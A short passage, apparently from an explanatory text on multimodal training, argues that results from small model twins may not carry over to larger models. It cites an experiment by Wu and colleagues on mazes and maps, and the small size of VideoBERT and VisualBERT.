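Smaller twins are affordable to train, but their results may not hold for larger models. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the advantage on mazes and maps was barely visible in the two smallest models, with 71 and 128 million active parameters, and much larger at three billion. VideoBERT and VisualBERT are about the size of those smallest models, so their small gains are weak evidence of what images contribute to a model many times larger.
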